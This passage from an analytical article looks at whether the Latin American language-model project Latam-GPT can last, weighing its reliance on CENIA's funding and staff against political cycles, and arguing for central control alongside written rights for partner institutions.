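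The larger risk is that officials will forget Latam-GPT is an option unless Barceló's team has a regular opportunity to show them what it can do. OpenAI will have a monthly meeting to propose projects to the science ministry, while CENIA's quarterly reports to ANID concern its finances.

### Can a regional project last?

Brookings argued before the launch that Latam-GPT depends on coordination that can "outlast political and funding cycles". It doubted that the region's institutions could stay committed, because a model needs constant updates and many of the best researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad. It also wanted Indigenous peoples, migrants and marginalised groups to help check the model. CENIA has no known procedure for this.

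Rivero is more worried about governments. Frequent changes of political priorities have interrupted science policy across Latin America, and Rivero fears they will do the same to Latam-GPT. Rivero's example is the fibre-optic network that UNASUR, which collapsed in 2019, never built.

The comparison is useful, but the two projects could fail in different ways. An international cable is worth little until several governments have agreed on a route and paid for their sections, so one or two reluctant countries can ruin it. Latam-GPT never needed that kind of agreement, because CENIA signed up institutions one at a time. If a Peruvian library had refused, the model would have had less Peruvian text but would still have existed. Rivero acknowledges that the project differs in scale and structure.

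Latam-GPT is therefore less vulnerable than UNASUR's network to disputes between governments, but problems in Chile put it at greater risk. A cut in CENIA's core funding or the loss of a few senior engineers could stop the next version even if every partner abroad wanted to continue. No other institution is known to have the corpus, training code and experience needed to take over. The released weights would remain available but slowly go out of date.

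Criticism also came from the digital-rights organisation Access Now. In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, Giandana Gigena (2026) used the launch of Latam-GPT to ask what the region should prioritise in technical innovation.

#### The case for one lead institution

Brookings also provides an argument for CENIA's dominance. Citing SEA-LION, Singapore's language-model project for Southeast Asia, it concludes that AI projects across several countries succeed when they have centralised governance and deep resources, and that Latin America mostly lacks both. Latam-GPT does have centralised governance, since CENIA controls its development, but it badly lacks resources. Giving 75 institutions a vote would weaken central control without bringing in any money.

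There are also practical reasons for one institution to lead the project. Someone has to sign contracts, account for grants and take responsibility if data leaks, and a loose alliance can't easily do any of these. Engineers also have to make many technical decisions quickly during training. If a run on 256 rented GPUs starts to go wrong, they can't wait for a committee spread across 15 countries to discuss settings such as the learning rate.

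These arguments justify having one operator, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving the partners without written rights over non-urgent matters. CENIA could keep control of the engineering and still promise to ask data partners before using their text for a new purpose. It could also let a small committee from several countries choose the languages and regional tests for the next version. Neither step would cost much or delay a training run, and partners would have more reason to stay if CENIA's funding or leadership changed again.
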